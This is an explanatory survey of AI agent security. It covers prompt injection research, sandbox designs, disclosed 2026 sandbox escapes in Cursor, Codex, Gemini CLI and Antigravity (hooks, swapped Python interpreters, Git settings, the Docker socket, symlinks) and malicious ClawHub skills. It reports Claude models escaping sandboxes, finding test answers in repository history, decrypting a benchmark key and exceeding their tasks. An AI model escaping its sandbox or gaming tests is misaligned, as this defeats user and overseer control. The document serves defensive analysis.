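# Security analysis of AI agents and their sandboxes

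## Agents, sandboxes and the methods of endpoint security

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which commands to run. A programmer can ask an agent why a login page fails, and it will read source files, install packages, edit code and run tests until it has an answer. This access makes agents attractive to attackers, and it also means an agent can take the same harmful actions an attacker would. Many developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Security analysis of agents is the study of how agents and their sandboxes fail. Most of its methods come from endpoint security, the older field of protecting individual computers from malicious software.

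### The agent loop

A language model only generates text, so to act on a computer it needs a harness, the ordinary software that builds its prompts, runs the commands it requests and applies permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a shell command. The harness executes the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

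So the model has no direct access to the computer. Everything it reads or starts passes through the harness, which can keep a record of the exchange, called the transcript. The prompt also accumulates earlier steps, so a line from a web page the agent fetched in step 3 is still part of the model's input at step 30, unless the harness has replaced the history with a summary.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest has about 100 lines and a single tool, the shell. The shell alone lets an agent do most of what the user's account can do. Users then add more tools and instructions. Nine of the eleven harnesses accept skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task. Eight accept MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model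 Context Protocol.

### Two directions of threat

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by origin: outside attackers, misuse by the user, and misbehaviour by the model. Regrouping them by direction helps someone investigating an incident.

Attackers can target an agent through the text it reads, the add-ons it loads, or flaws in its harness and the surrounding software. These flaws are ordinary software vulnerabilities, and a patch usually fixes them.

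An agent can also do the attacking itself. A human may direct it to break into a system, or it may cross a boundary unasked while pursuing its task. Anthropic reports that Claude models, with no outside attacker involved, have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Anthropic expects better models to make fewer plain mistakes but find more unexpected routes around restrictions, so improving the models does not by itself reduce the problem.

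An agent can be both the target of an attack and a threat in a single incident, because an agent under an attacker's influence acts against its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included instructions to steal cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt came from the legitimate user, so its source gave no sign of an attack.

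### Why models obey text that they should only read

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. In its indirect form, an attacker with no access to the agent plants the text in a file, web page or tool result that the agent will read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model approves it.

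Security engineers tend to liken prompt injection to SQL injection, an old and solved problem, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because a language model cannot separate commands from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database engine separately, so the engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that a party without them can steer, and doubts that any fix will ever be complete. The practical advice is to limit what the surrounding system can do, using safeguards that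 do not depend on a model's judgement.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by labelling each part of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and training models to give some roles more authority than others. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, devised a formal measure of this separation, and none of the models they tested achieved a high degree of it. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning either didn't improve separation much or made the models less useful.

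Those models are now old, but more recent work suggests why the weakness persists. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of text in the labels of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which label was present. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Text that the model had produced as its own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with every line labelled as the user's. The model's internal representation of who was speaking therefore depended on the style of the text rather than the label.

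That test used one conversation and one small open model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. The link to actual attacks is stronger evidence. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Attackers control the style of their text, so they don't need to forge a label.

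How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and on how many times the attacker tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger, so these rates are closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of real-world rates. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On a different Gray Swan test, Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.7 had a failure rate of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts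 that adapted to the model's responses. The higher rate is the relevant one when an attacker can keep trying.

### What each kind of sandbox relies on

The simplest safeguard is to ask the user before each risky command, but it quickly becomes less effective. In Anthropic's usage data, people approved roughly 93% of such prompts. A sandbox replaces most of these decisions with fixed limits on what the agent can do.

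To open a file, start a process or send data, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Types of sandbox differ mainly in which software handles that request.

The lightest kind of sandbox runs the agent's commands on the host's own kernel, which blocks some requests. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls by type, Landlock limits the files a process can reach, and bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the file system and other processes. Seatbelt imposes similar restrictions on macOS. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt, and that it keeps certain sensitive directories read-only even inside a project the agent may otherwise edit. Such restrictions add almost no start-up time, but their strength depends on the host kernel and on how well the rules are written.

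A container packages a program with its own files and its own view of processes and network, but it still shares the host's kernel. This is its weakness, because a kernel bug affects every container on the host, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, describes ChatGPT's data-analysis feature running Python code in such containers. The benchmark SandboxEscapeBench measures how well containers confine a capable model.

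A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the workload and the host. The best known is gVisor, which intercepts system calls so that the workload can reach far less of the host kernel's code. Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. This approach somewhat reduces speed and compatibility, and *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) notes that any error in gVisor itself becomes a security problem.

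A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features separate from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. In Firecracker, a widely used example, that software emulates only a few simple devices. *Tracekit Box*, which presents a Firecracker-based system, considers this the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine, with boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a rival system built on operating-system restrictions, objects that a microVM is excessive for a Python command that finishes in 50 milliseconds. Each paper is promoting its own system, but both can be right, because startup overhead matters more to an agent that runs thousands of tiny commands than to one long job.

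A sandbox may not cover every command an agent runs. Five of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues read have no built-in sandbox. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the harness's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's command sandbox similarly leaves out built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points) unless the user runs the whole program inside a sandbox. If the command sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, though an administrator can make this a hard failure instead. An analyst who is told that an agent "ran in a sandbox" therefore still needs to establish which of its processes did.

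### Protecting the host and restricting the network

An agent can do serious harm without leaving its sandbox, because the sandbox protects the host but not the data that the user has put inside it. Cohen and Fogel, who write for a security vendor, argue that a microVM containing cloud credentials is not meaningfully safer than a container containing them. Preventing the agent from sending data out requires restricting its network access, usually with an egress allowlist, which lists the destinations that a sandboxed program may contact.

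Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file system isolation and network isolation each fail without the other. A hijacked agent with open network access can send out any file it can read, and one with open file system access can tamper with its environment to gain network access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore routes traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against an allowlist. The restriction also applies to every script and subprocess that a command starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Linux version uses Bubblewrap to isolate files, a relay to carry network traffic to the proxy, and an optional seccomp filter to block a class of local channels between processes.

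Even a correct allowlist can let data out. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on the allowlist and the proxy let the upload through. Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry grants access to every function the destination offers, including file uploads. The repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials. A test of the virtual machine's isolation would not have found the flaw, because the virtual machine had worked as intended.

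### Methods from malware analysis

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. An analyst compares the file with known malware, extracts readable text such as network addresses, and if necessary reverse engineers the compiled code to recover its logic. This shows what the file could do, including actions it would take only on a certain date or a certain victim's machine. Malware authors respond by encrypting the code so that it unpacks only in memory.

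Dynamic analysis gets around that by running the program in an instrumented environment and recording the files it changes, the processes it starts and the addresses it contacts. The record covers only that run, which executes only part of the code, and malware that detects the test environment can stay idle.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on computers in daily use, where it records activity and flags or blocks sequences that resemble an attack. Security teams use it to find out whether an attack is under way and how it unfolded. Much of its value comes from the process tree, the record of which process started which. For example, a word processor that starts a shell, which then downloads and runs a file, is a classic sign of a malicious document, even though word processors and shells are both ordinary programs.

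The kernel is the natural place to observe events at this level, since every system call passes through it. On Linux, monitoring tools increasingly use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they will finish and will not corrupt memory. These programs can record each new process, opened file or network connection without changes to the monitored software.

All these methods work best when the behaviour of interest comes from a program's code. An agent's code is mostly its harness, which is the same whether the agent repairs a bug or leaks a key. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AgentSight* that static analysis cannot determine what an agent will do, because the user's request works like source code that exists only at runtime. That holds for the agent's actions, but static analysis can still answer other questions. Barbaste and colleagues established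 from source code alone which harnesses contain a sandbox, and an analyst can read a skill's scripts before an agent loads them. Dynamic analysis is also less reliable for agents, because the same request can lead to different commands next time. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, one run in 25 ended without the theft, and an analyst who had seen only that run would have judged the prompt safe.

Strong isolation makes EDR difficult because it also keeps defenders from seeing what happens inside the sandbox. When companies asked why their EDR software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic answered that a virtual machine appears from the host as one opaque process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these do not replace live monitoring.

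### One installation in three records

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to install a small, harmless Python project and run its tests. In this invented and simplified example, the agent's transcript, the process tree and the system call log would contain roughly the following.

| Step | Transcript | Process tree | System calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the instructions | A file-reading tool call and the text of the project's README | No new process, as the harness reads the file itself | The harness opens and reads one file |
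| Install the packages | One shell command and a few lines of output ending in success | Harness, shell, package manager, build script, compiler | Thousands of calls: connections to the package registry, files written, programs started |
| Run the tests | One shell command and a count of passed tests | Harness, shell, Python, test processes | Source files read, temporary files written and deleted |
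| Report to the user | A sentence stating that the project works | No new process | Encrypted traffic between the harness and the model's provider |

The transcript records the user's request and the agent's stated steps, but almost nothing of what happens when those steps run. For example, installing a package can run scripts written by the package's author, and only what those scripts print reaches the transcript. Most users see even less. Dziemian and colleagues observe that people tend to read only the final reply, and that tool logs are too long and complex to inspect effectively.

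The process tree fills part of that gap by showing the build script, the compiler and the processes that started them. It doesn't show that the README was read, because reading a file doesn't start a process, and it doesn't show why any of the processes were started.

System calls are the most complete record of an agent's effects, but they are the hardest to interpret. They are numerous and don't show what the user wanted, and the agent's traffic to its model is unreadable at this level. Zheng and colleagues write that a monitor at this level cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked one writing a malicious payload. They call the distance between an agent's intent and its recorded actions the semantic gap. Their tool, AgentSight, tries to close it by matching kernel events with the agent's traffic to its model.

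Zheng and colleagues go further and call system events without that context "meaningless noise", which is too harsh because some events are suspicious on their own. Suppose one of the packages had contained a build script that read the user's private login key and sent it to an unknown server. The transcript and the final reply could have stayed the same, and the process tree might have gained one unremarkable branch. But the system calls would show the script opening the key file. A build script has no reason to do that when installing a Python project, so an analyst could raise the alarm without knowing what the user had asked for. Now suppose instead that the README had told the agent to install one more package, a malicious one that did nothing suspicious until later. The system calls would show an ordinary download from an ordinary registry. Only the transcript would contain the instruction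 that caused the download, along with the user's request, which never mentioned that package.

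## Coding agents turned against their users through files they read

A coding agent reads the files in its project, including documentation, code comments and READMEs that strangers wrote. Any of these can carry a prompt injection that hijacks the agent, and the sandbox then has to limit what the agent can do. In July 2026, two security firms published nine flaws that let a hijacked agent get around the sandbox's limits. Cato Networks reported two, both in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Pillar Security reported seven in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, Google's terminal tool Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity.

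*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises Pillar's findings. In most of them, the agent followed the sandbox's rules, and a trusted program outside the sandbox did the damage by acting on something the agent had written or requested. The first five rows of the table are examples of this. In the last two rows, the sandbox's rules were wrong.

| Product | What the agent used | Assumption that failed | Vendor's response |
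|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project | Project settings are only data | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's Python environment | Files in the project do nothing by themselves | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git's stored settings | Git keeps its settings in one known place | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor's task settings | A list of sensitive file names is complete | Accepted as valid, downgraded as hard to exploit |
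| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Confining the agent's process confines its effects | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and the Gemini CLI team did not class it as a vulnerability |
| Codex | A Git command on the "safe" list | A command's name shows what it will do | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | Features of macOS | The sandbox profile blocks every dangerous operation | Accepted as valid, downgraded as hard to exploit |

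### Files that a trusted program later runs

Coding sandboxes usually let the agent write inside the project folder and block writes elsewhere. This protects the rest of the machine only if programs outside the sandbox don't run commands from the project's files. But many of these files control how developers' tools build, test and check the code, and those tools often run outside the sandbox.

Hooks are the plainest example, because they exist to run commands automatically, for instance at the end of the agent's turn. For compatibility, Cursor could read hook settings in Claude Code's format. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) showed that the sandboxed agent could write such a settings file, and that Cursor then ran the command with the user's own permissions and without asking. If the agent had run the same command directly, it would have been subject to the sandbox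 and the approval rules. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (NVD, 2026), gives the flaw a severity of 8.5 out of 10 and lists version 3.0.0 as the fix.

Cohen proposes that Cursor either ask for approval before running a hook from the project, naming the command and the file it came from, or run hooks inside the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. He considers the sandbox the stronger remedy. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, which supports his view because they would probably approve the hook too.

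The same problem occurs less obviously in Python projects, many of which contain a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own Python interpreter and packages. When a project opens, Cursor's bundled Python extension looks for these environments and briefly runs each interpreter to learn its version. Lisichkin found in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (2026) that the extension did this outside the sandbox, while the agent inside the sandbox could replace the interpreter. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore replace the interpreter with a malicious program, which the extension would run outside the sandbox when it checked the version.

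The extension recognises a Python environment by the files in it and ignores the folder's name, so blocking writes to folders with the usual environment names would not fix this. Lisichkin recommends either turning off the automatic search or stopping the agent from creating or changing the files that make up an environment.

Rules that protect files by name can miss other files that let an agent run commands. Git, the tool that records a project's history, can run commands specified in its settings, and a sandboxed agent in Cursor could once write those settings. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26268*, an entry from Croatia's computer emergency response team, lists version 2.5 as the fix. But *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Cursor protected the obvious location and missed other places where Git can keep trusted settings. Cursor closed that gap in version 3.0.0.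 Antigravity had a similar gap. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that its file-writing tools blocked changes to Git's folder and to several sensitive file names in the editor's settings folder, but the agent could still write a task that the editor later ran automatically.

An agent can also hand work to a program outside its sandbox without using a file. Docker Desktop, which many developers use to run containers, includes a background service with broad access to the user's files. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could send requests to this service when the user had turned on network access. All three sandboxes denied everything by default and then allowed what the agent needed, as security engineers recommend. But they restricted only the agent's own process, so Docker's service, which ran outside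 the sandbox, could still take actions that the agent could not.

The remedy is to block the agent's access to such services unless the user needs them. Some users need them to build and test containers, which is ordinary development work, so this exposure is hard to remove for them without also removing a feature.

### Faults in the sandbox's own rules

*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes the two flaws Cato reported, which were errors in Cursor's enforcement code. Version 2 of Cursor ran the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox without asking the user first. Each command could write to the folder it ran in, called its working directory, which was normally the project folder. But the model could name a different working directory when it requested a command, and Cursor made that folder writable without checking it. A hijacked agent could therefore give itself write access to a folder outside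 the project.

The second flaw involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Before the agent wrote to a file, Cursor followed any link to find the real destination and check that it was inside the project. If Cursor could not work out the destination, it checked the link's own location instead. The link was inside the project, so Cursor allowed the write even when the link's target was outside.

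Either flaw let the agent overwrite the helper program that applied the sandbox, after which the agent's commands ran unsandboxed. The user only had to make a harmless request that led the agent to read the attacker's text, for example in a web search result. Ravia reports a critical severity score of 9.8 out of 10 for both flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* lists 9.3, also critical, for the working-directory flaw under version 4.0 of the scoring system. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549*, the official record of the link flaw, includes a US government assessment from 25 June 2026 that found no exploitation.

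Ravia observes that a remote attacker normally cannot choose a program's working directory or create links on someone's machine, so developers could treat both as the user's choices. Prompt injection undermines that assumption because an outsider can now influence the agent that makes those choices. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0. More generally, the harness should set the boundary without relying on the model, and it should refuse any write whose destination it cannot determine.

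Pillar's last two findings concern lists of allowed or blocked operations. Codex had a list of supposedly safe commands that it could run without approval, including a Git command that normally just displays information. With certain arguments, that command could also write files or start other programs. OpenAI fixed this and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed every operation except those on Google's list of blocked ones. Cohen and colleagues describe such a list as "always one entry short" and recommend denying everything by default. That removes the need to anticipate every dangerous feature of an operating system, but the Docker finding shows that it is not enough by itself.

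Network rules can also fail. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations. Vercel told AIR it needed time to find a fix. AIR had seen no evidence of exploitation but could not rule it out.

### Changes between approval and execution

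A program has a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw if something can change after the program approves it and before the program uses it. In the classic case, a program checks a file and another process swaps the file before the program opens it.

Agents can make the gap between approving a command and running it much longer. Suppose a user reads a project's harmless test script and allows an agent to run it at any time. An hour later, the agent follows an instruction in a README to edit the script, then runs it under the old approval, even though the user never approved the changes.

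*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a real case in Cursor. Some commands built into the shell could run without approval, even when the user's list of approved commands was empty. An agent could use them to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. A familiar Git or Python command could then do something harmful, because the user's approval covered the command's text but not the environment in which it would run. Docker, the container software company, points out that teams who maintain such lists expect a prompt before anything dangerous happens. In this case, the prompt could appear and still mislead them.

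The disclosure timeline in *The Agent Security Paradox* suggests the problem was hard to fix. Cursor received the report in August 2025, called the problem a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026.

An action can also happen before the check on it is complete. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes such a flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111. When a user opened an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asked whether to trust it, but code from the project could run before the user answered.

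The direct remedy is to repeat the check immediately before use, or to tie an approval to the exact content the user saw. Neither is easy to apply to everything an agent handles. Rashidi describes *Mind the Gap*, the first study devoted to such flaws in agents. It tested three defences together on 66 tasks, and the combination reduced the share of runs containing a flaw from 12% to 8%.

### What the research covers and lacks

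Rashidi's paper surveys research on execution security, meaning the controls between an agent's decision and the machine that carries it out. It sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories. The largest are access control and tests of whether agents can escape or misuse their environment, with six papers each, followed by isolation designs, with five. Only two papers deal mainly with TOCTOU (time-of-check to time-of-use). The field is young, with 31 of the 39 papers dating from 2025 or 2026.

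Rashidi identifies five gaps. The first is that researchers test isolation and access control separately, so nobody can say which stops more attacks or how much combining them helps. Another is that the designers of a defence usually write the attacks used to test it. ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub, found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. None of the proposed defences in the survey has been tested against those bypasses.

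The third gap is that papers on TOCTOU and papers on MCP servers don't cite each other, although a harness that checks a tool's description once and trusts it for every later call makes the same mistake as one that trusts an old check of a file. The fourth is that the proposed controls assume the policy is correct. Pillar's findings suggest that this matters in practice, since Codex's list of safe commands and Antigravity's macOS profile both allowed too much.

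Coding agents can also take actions nobody requested when no attacker is involved. In one study, Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it did in 17.1% of cases when that statement was removed. Access controls may not prevent this, because the agent can already have permission for the extra actions.

These gaps are plausible, but the evidence for them is partly indirect. Rashidi infers several from missing citations and shared tests, and concedes that the search was not exhaustive. Eight of the 17 categories contain a single paper. The survey also has no category for programs outside the sandbox that act on an agent's files, although most of Pillar's findings depend on such programs. The closest work is perhaps YoloFS, a proposed file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and can undo them. If other programs could not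 see a change until the user accepted it, an editor could not run anything in it before then.

### How analysts find such flaws

An analyst looking for these flaws first identifies the tools the harness offers the model, the commands that skip approval, and whether the harness's rules examine names, paths or actual effects. The analyst then lists everything the agent can write and every program that reads it. Any of those programs that runs outside the sandbox and can execute code is a candidate. Cohen and colleagues recommend this approach and also include the background services the agent can contact.

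Much of this work is static analysis, in which the analyst reads the harness's source code where it is available, the sandbox profile and the documentation of surrounding tools. One productive method is to compare how a permission checker interprets a command with how the shell interprets it. *BadVibes*, a 2026 Black Hat presentation, applies this method to Gemini CLI and PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. Gemini CLI's checker extracted the commands from a line of text and compared them with its rules. But PowerShell is also a full programming language, and it can start programs in ways the checker did not count as commands. The presentation lists more than 20 flaws of this general class, command injection, across more than ten coding agents, including four each in Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro and three in Cursor.

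Running the product, an ordinary form of dynamic analysis, shows whether a handoff that looks possible in the code actually happens. To test the Python flaw, Lisichkin added a fake Python interpreter to the project and had it record which process started it. The process tree showed that it was Cursor's extension host, which runs editor extensions outside the sandbox. He got the same result with the fake interpreter in folders called "data_cache" and "build_output", which confirmed that blocking the usual folder names would not help.

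That entry would be much less useful to someone monitoring a developer's computer, because starting Python when a project opens is normal behavior for an editor. EDR software would have to connect the agent's writing of a file to a program outside the sandbox running it, possibly hours later. Most of the necessary data already exists in records of file writes and new processes, but the software also has to identify which writes came from the agent.

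Cohen and colleagues sell an endpoint product based on this idea and claim that every escape in their series produces the same sequence of write, read and execution. The claim fits the hook, Python, Git and task findings, but it is less convincing for the Docker finding, where the decisive step was a request to a background service.

Cato's flaws should leave a clearer trace when an attacker uses them to disable the sandbox. Only an installer or updater should normally replace the editor's sandbox helper, so a change to that file at any other time is suspicious. File-monitoring software could flag the change without any information about agents or prompts.

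### The dispute over responsibility

Cato reported its two flaws to Cursor on 19 February 2026, and Cursor rejected them four days later. According to Ravia, Cursor said its threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against, did not include misuse of MCP servers, even through standard integrations such as the one for Linear, a project-management service. Cato went directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports on 26 February. Cursor released the fixes on 2 April, and the flaws received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, on 5 June.

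The faulty code was Cursor's own, and Cato's attack could arrive through a web search result or a trustworthy service that contained an attacker's text, so it didn't require a malicious service. Cursor's first position had some merit, because users decide which services to connect and an editor's developer can't vouch for everything those services return. But a sandbox that works only when the agent reads harmless text provides little protection against prompt injection.

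OpenAI had a stronger case on the Docker finding. Its reviewers agreed that Codex should not behave this way, but noted that Codex blocks access to such local services unless the user allows it. Lisichkin had turned on network access for his test. OpenAI paid him for the report, classed it as informational and declined to assign a CVE number. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Cursor received essentially the same report, rated it high severity and changed the product, even though the attack there also depended on a network setting the user had to turn on.

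Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but downgraded them because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. The competition results from Dziemian and colleagues give this reasoning some support, since most individual injection attempts failed. It is still a weak reason to leave a flaw unfixed, because developers open unfamiliar repositories all the time and an attacker can plant the same text in many of them.

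The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* counted three vendors that had patched, but Pillar's own account describes patches only from Cursor and OpenAI. Google may have addressed part of the problem separately. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* on Google's developer forum, Antigravity 2.1.1, released on 22 June, asks for confirmation in strict mode before the agent accesses the editor's settings folder. It is unclear whether Pillar's report prompted that change.

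These decisions affect what customers can find out. Many security teams track flaws by CVE number, but the ten flaws that Black Hat lists for Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Kiro had none. The hacking contest Pwn2Own offers one possible standard for what should count as a vulnerability. Rashidi reports that its May 2026 event in Berlin accepted attacks on coding agents that began with something the attacker controlled, such as a web page or repository, and worked during common use. The organisers excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary and attacks that required the user to switch off permissions. Cato's flaws would probably have qualified. It is less clear whether the Docker finding would have, because the user first has to loosen a default setting.

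## Malicious skills and tool servers for agents

An attacker who publishes a malicious add-on doesn't need to find an accidental flaw like those in Cursor, Codex and similar products, because users install the add-on themselves and the agent then follows its instructions with their permissions. Skills are the easiest add-on to write, since the core of each one is a text document, usually called SKILL.md.

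The best-documented outbreak of malicious skills was in ClawHub, the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. Xiong and Zhang searched the skills' text for signs of twelve privileged capabilities, such as running shell commands or reading credentials, and found at least one in 85% of the skills they could evaluate. Useful skills often need such access, so a match doesn't mean a skill is dangerous. But 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment, so most of these skills had no visible sign that another user had looked at them.

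### The ClawHavoc campaign

In February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then in ClawHub and reported 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters, and some used misspellings of ClawHub's name. Their documentation looked professional but listed a helper program to install as a prerequisite, and that program was malware.

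The skill's own files therefore contained only a few sentences and a link, so an antivirus scanner had little to recognise. On Windows, the link led to a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot open. On macOS, it led to a disguised script that downloaded a second script, which downloaded the malware.

Koi's researchers examined the macOS program with ordinary reverse engineering. It had no Apple developer certificate, and only 17 of its text strings were readable because it decrypted the rest as it ran. But one function name showed that it copied whole folders except for selected files, and its list of system functions showed that it could run shell commands in the background. Koi concluded that it belonged to the Atomic Stealer family, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

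Koi's list of what the program steals describes the malware family in general and isn't based on a recorded run of this sample. The identification of the program as Atomic Stealer is still fairly secure, because Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, notes that Trend Micro separately confirmed Atomic Stealer in ClawHub skills.

Two of the six skills outside the main campaign had working code for searching a prediction market. A command hidden about 180 lines into that code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed the command.

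### Why the counts differ

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 17%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the lowest in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, which used the strictest test. They searched 98,380 skills from two registries other than ClawHub for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed rules for code and a language model for written instructions. They then ran each of the 4,287 candidates this produced in a container with decoy credentials and recorded its network traffic, system calls and file changes.

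In 762 cases the run produced at least one warning sign, such as a decoy credential leaving the container. Two researchers reviewed those cases and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, all of which the registries later removed. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that resemble malware, such as password managers and security testing programs.

Koi says that its researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding, but it gives no criteria. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen from 12% to under 8%. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing Cisco, reports that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, which would be true only if the registry had about 4,000 skills.

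The highest estimate comes from Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks, according to Unit 42. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure from the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills. TechInformed reports that Snyk also found 283 skills with critical flaws that exposed credentials. Those flaws were not necessarily deliberate.

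| Source | Skills examined | Skills counted | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 in ClawHub | 341 (12%) | A researcher judged the skill malicious |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 in ClawHub | 824 (under 8%) | Continued scanning by Koi |
| Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues | 3,984 in ClawHub | 76 (1.9%) | Confirmed malicious payload |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two other registries | 157 (0.16%) | Suspicious behaviour in a run, confirmed by two reviewers |
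| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 in ClawHub | 24,148 (39%) | At least one automated scanner called it suspicious or malicious |

A count of scanner warnings would be a misleading estimate of malware. ClawHub's language-model scanner labelled 22,862 of the skills in the last row suspicious and only one malicious.

The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious ClawHub skills and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. In Liu and colleagues' data, one publisher uploaded 85 of the 157 malicious skills, using largely the same text to imitate a different brand in each. The share of malicious skills in a registry can therefore depend mostly on how many copies a few people uploaded.

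### Harm in code and harm in instructions

One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed was a calculator whose script gave an attacker remote control of the machine. An analyst can detect this by reading the script or by running the skill and seeing the calculator open an outside connection. Guo and colleagues found functionally identical code in an older malicious Python package, so existing knowledge of malware applies directly to this skill.

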